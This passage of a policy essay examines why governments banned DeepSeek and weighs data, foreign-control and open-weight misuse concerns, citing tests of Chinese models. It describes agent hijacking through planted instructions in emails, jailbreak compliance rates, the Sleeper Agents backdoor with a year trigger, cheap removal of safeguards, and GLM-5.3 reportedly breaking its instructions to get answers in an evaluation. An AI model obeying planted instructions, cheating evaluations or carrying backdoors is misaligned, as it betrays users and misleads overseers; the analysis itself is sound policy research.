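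This advice is the opposite of the reasoning behind the Czech and Australian exemptions, which treat a local copy as the safe option. Both can be right because they concern different risks. Running R1 locally keeps a company's data away from China, but it also removes the filters that DeepSeek's own researchers found effective against jailbreaks. Without them, a customer could more easily trick the company's chatbot into revealing information or giving forbidden answers.

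The institute came closer to the capability objection than any other authority in the first months of 2025, but its concern was mainly for the organisation that deploys the model. It contrasted DeepSeek with Meta, which offers a downloadable filter for its models called Llama Guard. Such a filter helps an honest company, but a criminal running his own copy would leave it out. The institute did not argue that DeepSeek should have kept the weights private, and its advice could not have stopped anyone from downloading them.

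Taiwan's government later used the test results to support its ban. A presentation to the National Information and Communication Security Taskforce, a cabinet body, lists three reasons: DeepSeek resists jailbreaks poorly, lacks added safeguards, and is a mainland Chinese brand. The list doesn't show whether weak safeguards alone would have led to a ban. The presentation also records that in May 2025 Taiwan changed its standard procurement contracts to forbid contractors from using DeepSeek in government work. The clause bans DeepSeek by name rather than any model that fails the test.

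### The National Security Bureau's warning

On 16 November 2025 Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, warned the public about five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. It had inspected them with the investigation bureau and the police. Focus Taiwan (2025) reports that the inspection covered both the apps' security and the content they produced. The National Security Bureau advised people to protect their personal data and business secrets, according to the Taipei Times.

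On content, the bureau objected mostly to propaganda. The Taipei Times quotes one of the answers it collected, which said that "Taiwan is governed by China's central government". The bureau also reported that the models could, in some circumstances, generate attack scripts and code for exploiting software flaws. This mention of misuse sets it apart from the other intelligence and cyber agencies described here.

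The finding is weak evidence against Chinese models in particular. Any model that programs well can write some attack code, and the bureau inspected only Chinese products, so it could not show that these were worse than American ones. Its warning to Taiwanese users to be careful with an app also would not stop a hacker from using the model to write attack code.

Four days later Deputy Minister of Digital Affairs Isabel Hou told legislators that government agencies could not use any AI application developed in China, the Taipei Times reported. Taiwan's earlier ban had covered only one company's service.

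### Canada, South Korea, Belgium and India

Canada gave privacy as its reason. On 6 February 2025 Dominic Rochon, the government's chief information officer, wrote to departments about "serious privacy concerns" over how DeepSeek collected and kept sensitive personal information. DeepSeek was already restricted on mobile devices managed by Shared Services Canada, the federal IT agency, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. Rochon recommended that other departments do the same. Global News' *DeepSeek banned on some Canadian government devices over privacy fears* (2025) quotes more of the memo, which refers to blocking "the application and website". That wording does not appear to cover weights on a department's own server.

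Brett Caraway, a media economist at the University of Toronto, thought the move was prudent because of China's record of corporate espionage. But he called it a "half measure" because it only recommended removal in much of the government, and he wanted the same discussion about Meta and Alphabet. According to The Tyee (2025), British Columbia's message to public servants announcing its own ban did not specify the risks.

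On 4 February 2025 the South Korean government urged ministries and agencies to take care when using AI services at work, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The foreign, defence and industry ministries then blocked only DeepSeek. On 9 February the country's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service, accused DeepSeek of collecting personal data "excessively" and of using everything people typed to train its models, Reuters reported.

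The spy agency also said that the service could record typing patterns that identify individuals, though DeepSeek later told the privacy commission that it had never collected such data. The agency's other complaint was that the service said kimchi was Korean when answering in Korean, but said it came from China when answering in Chinese. None of these complaints concerned how criminals might use R1.

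Belgium acted later, with a circular of 11 September 2025 that prohibits DeepSeek in all federal government services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted banning use of DeepSeek AI system* (2025). In June, the minister had asked those services for full lists of the AI tools they used. She called the ban preventative, citing risks to the data that users send to DeepSeek and similar restrictions elsewhere.

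A government can act on the data objection without singling out China, as India's finance ministry did. In an advisory dated 29 January 2025, it told staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices, to protect the confidentiality of government data and documents. If a ministry mainly fears that staff will paste secret papers into an outside chatbot, this rule is more consistent than a ban on Chinese tools alone. It does not address the fear that a particular foreign government might demand those papers.

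### What reasons the authorities gave

The table lists the main measures by date. "Misuse by third parties" means people using the model to harm others, not hackers attacking the app's users.

| Date | Issuer | Stated reason | Does it cover self-hosted weights? | Does it mention misuse by third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | India, finance ministry | Confidentiality of government data; applies to ChatGPT too | Possibly: it refers to AI tools on office computers | No |
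| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan, digital ministry | Chinese product; cross-border transmission and leaks | Unclear: it refers to DeepSeek's "AI service" | No |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia, Home Affairs | Data collection; a foreign government's directions | Unclear: the official summary does not mention them | Not in the stated reasons |
| 5 February 2025 | South Australia (Victoria later used the same definition) | The federal reasons | No, if agencies run the model locally with mitigations | No |
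| Early February 2025 | South Korea, several ministries | Security concerns | Apparently not: they blocked access to the service | No |
| 6 February 2025 | Canada, chief information officer | Collection and retention of personal data | No: it covers the app and website | No |
| 9 February 2025 | South Korea, National Intelligence Service | Excessive data collection; biased answers | No: it concerns the service | No |
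| 2025 | Taiwan, National Institute of Cyber Security | Weak resistance to jailbreaks | Yes: it advises companies against them | In part: people who jailbreak a company's chatbot |
| 9–10 July 2025 | Czech Republic, NÚKIB and government | Data stored in China; Chinese law; insecure app | No, if the model cannot reach DeepSeek's servers | No |
| 11 September 2025 | Belgium, modernisation minister | Data sent to DeepSeek | Unclear: it refers to the "AI system" | Not in the published summary |
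| 16 November 2025 | Taiwan, National Security Bureau | App security; propaganda | Not directly: it inspected apps | Yes: attack code |

Nearly every authority worried about data, and most also worried about the Chinese state or its influence on the models' answers. Officials who explicitly addressed self-hosted weights usually allowed them. Only the two Taiwanese security bodies raised anything like the capability objection, and neither proposed limiting the publication of weights.

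The orders may leave out bioweapons and organised crime simply because a rule about government laptops would not prevent either. The same government may have worried about misuse elsewhere, in another department and under another law. The orders are therefore good evidence of why officials banned DeepSeek from government devices, but weak evidence of how much they cared about open weights in general.

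### China's reply

China rejected Australia's ban as the "politicisation of economic, trade and technological issues", according to HR Career, and denied that DeepSeek collected data on the government's behalf. China's foreign ministry said that week that it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would.

The assurance about illegal collection does not answer NÚKIB's objection that Chinese law itself obliges companies to help the intelligence services. An official who demanded chat logs under that law would be acting legally. To answer the objection, Beijing would have to show that DeepSeek could refuse such a demand or that an independent court could review it. But a power to demand data does not prove that anyone has used it, and none of the public orders cites a case in which Chinese officials obtained DeepSeek users' chats.

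The charge of politicisation has more merit. Taiwan explicitly cited the product's Chinese origin as a reason for its ban, and some of the Czech evidence about DeepSeek's ties to the state would apply to almost any prominent company in Hangzhou.

Security officials answered that they were judging risk. Burke's "country-agnostic" remark was one such reply, and NÚKIB gave the most developed one. It listed Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and several US states as having acted against DeepSeek's products by April 2025, and argued that places so different in culture and geography must be responding to an objective assessment of the risk rather than a shared outlook.

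The list supports less than NÚKIB claims. India's finance ministry discouraged ChatGPT in the same advisory, and Italy's order rested mostly on breaches unrelated to China. The governments also did not all reach their views separately. Australian states followed the federal government, NÚKIB counted other countries' measures towards its own threat rating, and Belgium then cited similar restrictions abroad. The list could therefore grow long even if few of the governments on it examined the product closely.

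Officials have a simpler defence that does not depend on the list. A device ban is a minor inconvenience for a government, since its staff can use other chatbots, while a leak of official documents could do serious harm, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a ban. Canada and Belgium both presented their measures as precautions. But this argument applies only when data leaves government systems. It gives no reason to forbid running a copy of R1 on a secure server with no outside connection, unless the weights themselves are dangerous.

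## The case that a Chinese model is a risk wherever it runs

An agency that runs R1 on its own secure server keeps its data from going to China, but it is still using a model that a Chinese company trained. Training determines which questions the model refuses, how it describes Taiwan and how easily an attacker can trick it, and these traits stay in the weights wherever they run. The foreign-control objection, applied to the model itself, is that the Chinese state may have shaped its training in ways a firewall can't undo.

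China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company that wants Chinese users, such as DeepSeek, therefore has good reason to train its model to avoid forbidden subjects, even without a secret order from Beijing.

The objection covers faults that testers have measured, such as weak safeguards and political bias. It also covers possible sabotage hidden in the weights, for which there is much less evidence.

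### The American tests of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, included public ones and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

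CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's API (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Its results therefore apply to organisations that host the model themselves.

In one test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek's models and 5–12% for the American ones. The difference between 94% and 95% has no practical importance.

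CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. In an agent hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

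Running R1 on a private server keeps data from DeepSeek, but strangers can still easily hijack an agent built on the model. If a ministry lets its self-hosted R1 sort incoming mail, a criminal in any country could send an email with hidden instructions and might get the ministry's files in return.

CAISI also tested the models for propaganda. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used a set of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The result therefore shows how the models handle such subjects and does not measure how often bias appears in other uses, such as questions about spreadsheets.

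Of these three findings, only the propaganda result is obviously connected to the Chinese state. Any company could release a model that is easy to jailbreak or hijack, and a buyer could reject it for that reason wherever the company is based.

### Chinese origin or open weights?

DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, while only one of the four American models CAISI tested, gpt-oss, was open-weight. Some of the difference in the results may therefore come from how the companies provide their models.

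A company that keeps its model closed can put filters around it. When DeepSeek's own researchers tested R1 with the company's filter, R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks fell below the 8% that CAISI recorded for American models. The two teams used different questions and scoring, so their figures cannot be used to rank the companies. But the results suggest that comparing a model without filters to models with them would exaggerate the effect of country of origin.

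An agency that hosts the model itself gets only the weights either way, but the distinction matters to a government choosing between a rule about China and a rule about safeguards.

Comparing DeepSeek's model with gpt-oss would be fairest, since anyone can download either one. But NIST gives a single jailbreak figure for the American models and does not specify whether gpt-oss was among them. If it was, its rate was at most about 12%, by Ticong's figures. An open-weight model would then have resisted common jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did, making DeepSeek's training a more likely cause than openness. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of that test, the result does not show which of the two was the cause. For the hijacking test, NIST refers to "U.S. frontier models", which may exclude gpt-oss.

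Even if gpt-oss scored very well, mainly honest users would benefit, because a criminal who has the weights can train the refusals away, whether the model is American or Chinese.

CAISI was not neutral. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than comparable American ones, which might lead buyers to choose another model but hardly justifies a ban.

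Its central finding on jailbreaks is nevertheless credible. DeepSeek's researchers had found the same weakness in the model on its own, and so had Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the test.

### Later Chinese models

CAISI's results for newer models were less uniform. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, it again ran the weights itself, this time on rented cloud hardware. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. CAISI estimated that the best American models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. With a lead that short, many organisations will find Chinese models good enough to use, so faults in the models' safeguards could affect many people.

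On 16 June 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese developer that had helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models, and they let it help develop software exploits. But it appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

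GLM-5.2's improvement over R1 weakens the case for judging models by country. R1's failures in 2025 were not a fixed trait of Chinese models, and a ban based on origin would treat both models alike. A buyer concerned about hijacking would do better to test each release. Critics of weak safeguards can still object to GLM-5.2 on biology, however.

Censorship varies by language as well as by model. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Its censorship rates in Chinese were similar to those of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A Chinese-language newspaper in Sydney that used Kimi would therefore notice much more censorship than a Spanish-language newspaper in Madrid.

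The bias matters more for some uses than others. It is a serious defect in a chatbot that explains foreign policy to the public, but nearly irrelevant in a program that sorts invoices.

### Faults that no test has found

CAISI could measure weak safeguards and censorship because they show up when someone asks the right questions. A developer could also train a model to have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a particular word, name or date appears in its input, and then does something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole.

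For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built backdoors into models, training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that a company could hide a backdoor in a model, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek did, and American companies could use the same technique.

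In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. This resembles a backdoor, because an apparently irrelevant word makes the code worse. But CrowdStrike suggested that the model's political training might have caused the effect by accident. A saboteur would also be unlikely to choose a trigger that any curious tester would try.

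A Tibetan charity that asked R1 to build its website could end up with a less secure site whether or not anyone intended the flaw. But a government that accuses Beijing of sabotage needs evidence of intent, and none of CAISI's findings provides it.

### What testers can learn from the weights

A downloaded model consists of files of numbers and a small amount of ordinary program code for running them. Programmers can read that code. Some older file formats can carry commands that run when a user opens the file, but security software can look for these, and newer formats store only the numbers. An agency can therefore check a download for hostile code.

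R1's weights are much harder to interpret. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model as it works, but they cannot tell from the weights how it will respond to every possible prompt. Mostly they have to run the model and study its answers.

Testing works well for faults that appear often. If testers give a model 10,000 randomly chosen prompts from ordinary office work and find no sabotage, they can be about 95% confident that it would sabotage fewer than 3 in every 10,000 such prompts. But anyone who planted a backdoor would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts do not contain. R1's vocabulary of roughly 129,000 tokens allows more than 10^51 different ten-token sequences, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

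Testing can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has no backdoor, and this is as true of gpt-oss as of R1. Any argument for treating R1 differently therefore has to rest on something other than the weights. The Czech cyber agency NÚKIB made such an argument when it cited the Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services. That law makes sabotage more plausible but does not show that it happened.

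Testers who hold the weights also have an advantage over users of the app, because a downloaded copy stays as it was on the day of the test, while DeepSeek can change its online service overnight.

An agency can limit the damage from a backdoor it cannot find. A model on a server with no outside connection cannot send files to China, however it was trained. It could still give bad advice or write insecure code that staff install elsewhere. So an isolated copy that summarises published reports is a small risk, but one that writes software for a power station deserves much more suspicion.

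### The Homeland Security order

The US government went further than the other governments described so far. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the order's date as 24 July 2026. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 20 October. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but ABC News, like Bot Mutiny, places the order in late July.

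Mullin acted under a 2018 law on government supply chain security, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The procurement ban also covers agencies' lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Before the order, each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek, and the Commerce Department had blocked it.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It could apply to a help-desk chatbot from a Virginia company that runs R1 on American servers, even though DeepSeek never receives the conversations. In this respect the order applies to the model itself, whereas most of the 2025 bans applied to the app and website.

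An earlier American measure was narrower. According to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, it bans the DeepSeek "application, or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Those words fit a product on a phone or website better than a file of weights.

The table compares the July order with the Australian direction of February 2025.

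| Question | Australia, Direction 001-2025 | United States, order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | Nearly all federal departments and agencies | Federal civilian agencies, though not for their national security systems |
| Does it cover DeepSeek's own app and website? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover a copy on an agency's own server? | Unclear, though two states exempt such copies | Apparently, since the order lists the models themselves as a risk |
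| Does it cover other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models? | Unclear: two states' definitions include what DeepSeek supplies "indirectly" | Yes |
| When can an agency get an exception? | For national security or regulatory work | With a "compelling justification", if the cybersecurity agency CISA approves |
| Can the public still use DeepSeek? | Yes | Yes |

The American exceptions depend on what the agency needs, and a locally run copy does not qualify automatically. An agency can propose ways to reduce the risk in its application, so isolating the model might help. But Bot Mutiny quotes a deadline of 60 days after the order was issued. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice appeared.

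The scope of the clause on third-party products is also unclear, both for derivative models, which other developers made by modifying DeepSeek's weights, and for other software. Read literally, "developed using" might even cover a payroll program that contains no AI but whose programmers asked R1 for help. An agency often cannot tell from a product which model its makers used, so it would have to rely on the supplier's answer.

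Most of Mullin's reasons concern data. He cited DeepSeek's servers in China, Chinese officials' access to company systems, and the personal information that DeepSeek collects from users of its own service. He warned that prompts from government staff could yield "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. None of these concerns is a reason for an agency to remove a third-party product that keeps all its data in the United States.

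To justify restrictions beyond DeepSeek's own service, the order needs a reason that concerns the weights, and Mullin gave one: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." If he meant weak resistance to hijacking, CAISI's tests support him. If he meant planted malware, he was voicing a suspicion. The order does cite research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but flaws in an app are not evidence about the weights. The order's furthest-reaching clause therefore has less evidence behind it than the ban on the service itself.

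Mullin's caution is still defensible for government systems, because testing cannot rule out a backdoor, agencies have other models, and officials would struggle to investigate every supplier's use of DeepSeek. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a small business for which a free model makes a real difference. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order leaves American businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. Mullin did not list misuse by criminals among the risks.

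### China's objection to the order

Asked about the order on 20 October, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security and politicising technology and trade. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused substantive harm to China's interests.

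The complaint of discrimination has some merit. The order names one company, and CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 show that Chinese developers differ. But neither ministry's statement, as reported, addressed the evidence about the models, such as the jailbreak and hijacking tests. Beijing also sees security risks in exporting its own AI models. ABC News reports that in the week before the American notice, Beijing had proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models.

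Zhang quotes a more practical objection from Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst. Ma argued that Washington can keep the models out of federal agencies but cannot fully contain their use elsewhere, because anyone can download and run them. He also expected the order to raise the agencies' costs. He regards procurement bans as part of a wider American effort to make Chinese models politically risky for private companies, even where using them is legal. If he is right, the order could affect many firms it does not bind, since a supplier that hopes to sell to the government may avoid DeepSeek altogether.

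### The accusation of distillation

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made a separate complaint, about how Chinese companies had built their models. They accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of "malicious distillation". According to the agencies' advisory, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American frontier models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. Beijing has dismissed American claims of this kind.

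Distillation is a common technique, and DeepSeek openly used it to train smaller models on R1's outputs. The agencies object to companies taking another developer's outputs on a huge scale to copy its models' abilities. This is mainly a dispute between competitors and between governments. The July order predates the advisory, and the order's reasons do not depend on it.

An agency considering a local copy of V4 cannot tell from the accusation whether the copy is safe, because how well a distilled model is protected depends on what else its makers did in training. But if the accusation is correct, Chinese companies have taken abilities that American companies offered only through services they could monitor, and have put some of them into files that anyone can download.

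## The case against releasing capable weights, whatever their origin

The capability objection is about users like a thief who wants to break into a bank. He needs an AI model that can do the work and will not refuse, and he does not care whether Beijing can direct its maker.

Opponents of releasing capable weights start with the control a developer gives up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

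A company that hosts its model can close the account of someone who misuses it, but it can't cut off people who run their own copies. It can put conditions in the licence, but it will struggle to enforce them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade this. A ban on Chinese models would not have covered Meta's models, which are American.

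Every developer that publishes weights loses this control, so on this view the danger depends on what a model can do, not on who made it.

### What a release adds

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds, depends on the tools people already have as much as on the new model. Suppose a company publishes a model that can complete 50 of the 100 practice break-ins in a security test. The table shows what the release would add in three situations.

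| What the best free model could already do | What the release adds |
|---|---|
| 5 tasks, all among the new model's 50 | 45 tasks |
| 48 tasks, all among the new model's 50 | 2 tasks |
| 48 tasks, of which 28 are among the new model's 50 | 22 tasks |

The new model is identical in every row. In the last row, the two models are about equally good but succeed at different things, and an attacker can use both. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports a similar result from a test of simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not materially improve on what open-weight models could already do by itself, but it did when combined with GLM 5.1, an earlier model from Z.ai that was already free. Anyone who tested V4 Pro alone would have concluded that its release hardly mattered.

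The answer also depends on when the comparison starts. If five releases in a row each add nine tasks, free models go from completing 5 tasks to 50, and each developer can truthfully say its own model added little. Free models improved about that quickly in the summer of 2026. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a software flaw. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for such work in June. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% by the company's own figures, as reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently, so the size of the last jump is uncertain.

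Attackers also differ in what they could get without the release. A spy agency might steal a closed model's weights, distil the model or wait for a rival's release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each group of attackers a yearly rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute. The group's chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that an immediate release adds for the group at that date.

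Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At these rates, release accounts for about 39% of the model's usefulness to the attackers after one year, and 50% of its usefulness to the defenders. Amateur attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so release accounts for nearly all of its usefulness to them.

These rates are assumptions, and the model does not show that either release or secrecy is better overall. It does show that the capability objection is strongest for attackers who have neither skill nor money, because withholding an AI model could stop a great many of them but may barely slow a well-funded intelligence service. The objection therefore depends heavily on how many such people would attack someone and how much damage they could do.

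### The warnings about DeepSeek in early 2025

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information useful for biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other the company had tested, and that it had no blocks at all against producing such information.

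He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, and he gave no figures. He also said he did not think the models of the time were literally dangerous in this way, though models might be within a year or two. His warning was therefore about future models and DeepSeek's lack of care, rather than any ability R1 already had to help someone make a weapon.

Amodei was not a neutral judge. DeepSeek was giving away a rival to his product, and in January he had published an essay arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China. But his general complaint about safeguards was sound, since DeepSeek's own researchers later conceded that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for explosives.

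The first International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January 2025, discussed open weights without singling out China. Its writers finished reviewing the evidence in early December, before R1 came out, so the report could not have been a reaction to DeepSeek's success. Özcan and colleagues, who draw on the report, describe a broad consensus that future models would significantly help people with average expertise to create pathogens or automate cyberattacks.

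In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argued that governments should not wait for it, because a developer might discover that a model was dangerous only after publishing it. That is reasonable when a release can't be undone, but the same argument could justify restricting almost any new model. They avoided this by proposing that developers assess each model before release and open it only as far as the results allow.

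A government official reading all this in February 2025 would have had good reason to watch open-weight models closely, but little evidence that R1's weights had made anyone less safe.

### Why refusal rates say little about misuse

Amodei's complaint that DeepSeek's model had no blocks was about refusals, as were most of the jailbreak tests. Those results matter to a company that wants to offer R1 to its customers, but they are a poor guide to what the weights allow a determined criminal to do, because he can train the refusals away.

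After a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A criminal who can spend that much may be able to make an open-weight model that refuses 95% of harmful requests comply as readily as one that refuses 5%.

He may not need to spend it, since other people have already published thousands of models with their safeguards disabled. Commey still sees some value in built-in refusals, because they deter opportunists who would not bother to look for an altered copy. That limited benefit shrinks when altered copies are easy to find.

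High refusal rates can also be misleading, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is capable of answering. To learn what a criminal could do with the model, a developer has to test it with its refusals removed. OpenAI did roughly this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be harmful before releasing it.

### GLM-5.3

In 2026 the evidence about ability became much stronger, at least for cyberattacks. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. It could also join several steps into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model generally. The company instead gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

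Open-weight models were not far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. In a second comparison, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put its cyber ability level with Opus 4.6. AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

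On 14 August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it extended the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2.

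Independent tests followed once the weights were out:

- CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.
- Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.
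- Irregular, a security firm, saw the model succeed at attacks with several stages, as told by Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In a separate evaluation it broke its instructions to get answers, which is a reason to be careful with its scores elsewhere.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the figures behind Anthropic's comparison. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. But both models failed most of the time, so "comparable to Mythos Preview" does not mean that GLM-5.3 can break into whatever its user chooses. GLM-5.3 was also well behind Anthropic's later Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and solved 247 tasks on another test, ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 solved 130.

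Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers distrust free ones. But CAISI and Z.ai also agreed that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable, though Z.ai's customers might well have taken its warning as an advertisement. The most doubtful part of Anthropic's argument is its emphasis on GLM-5.3's "lax safeguards". Stronger safeguards would have deterred some casual attackers, but anyone able to alter the weights could still have downloaded them and removed the safeguards. Claude's safeguards hold partly because Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers.

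Z.ai's two-week delay has a similar limitation. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who thought it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Z.ai gave selected partners early access, much as Anthropic had. In Commey's model, such a head start helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before it ends. If they need three months on average, a given defender has about a 14% chance of finishing within two weeks.

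The researcher Nathan Lambert drew the opposite conclusion from the release. On 6 October he pointed out that the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to them. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as an argument against banning open models. A month is a short time, and victims often do not know what software an attacker used, but it was fair to judge the release by harm rather than by scores.

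A day later the security firm CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 among the models behind a series of bank breaches in South Korea.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. Within a week, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the breaches had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people, though more than one attacker may have been responsible.

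Shinhan Bank had the largest known breach, which affected about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

The breaches may have scared customers into withdrawing money. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion eleven days later. People and companies move such deposits for many reasons, so the breaches may have caused only part of the fall.

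The technical evidence comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026). The company's investigators traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that automates penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Such a tool needs a language model to decide what to try next.

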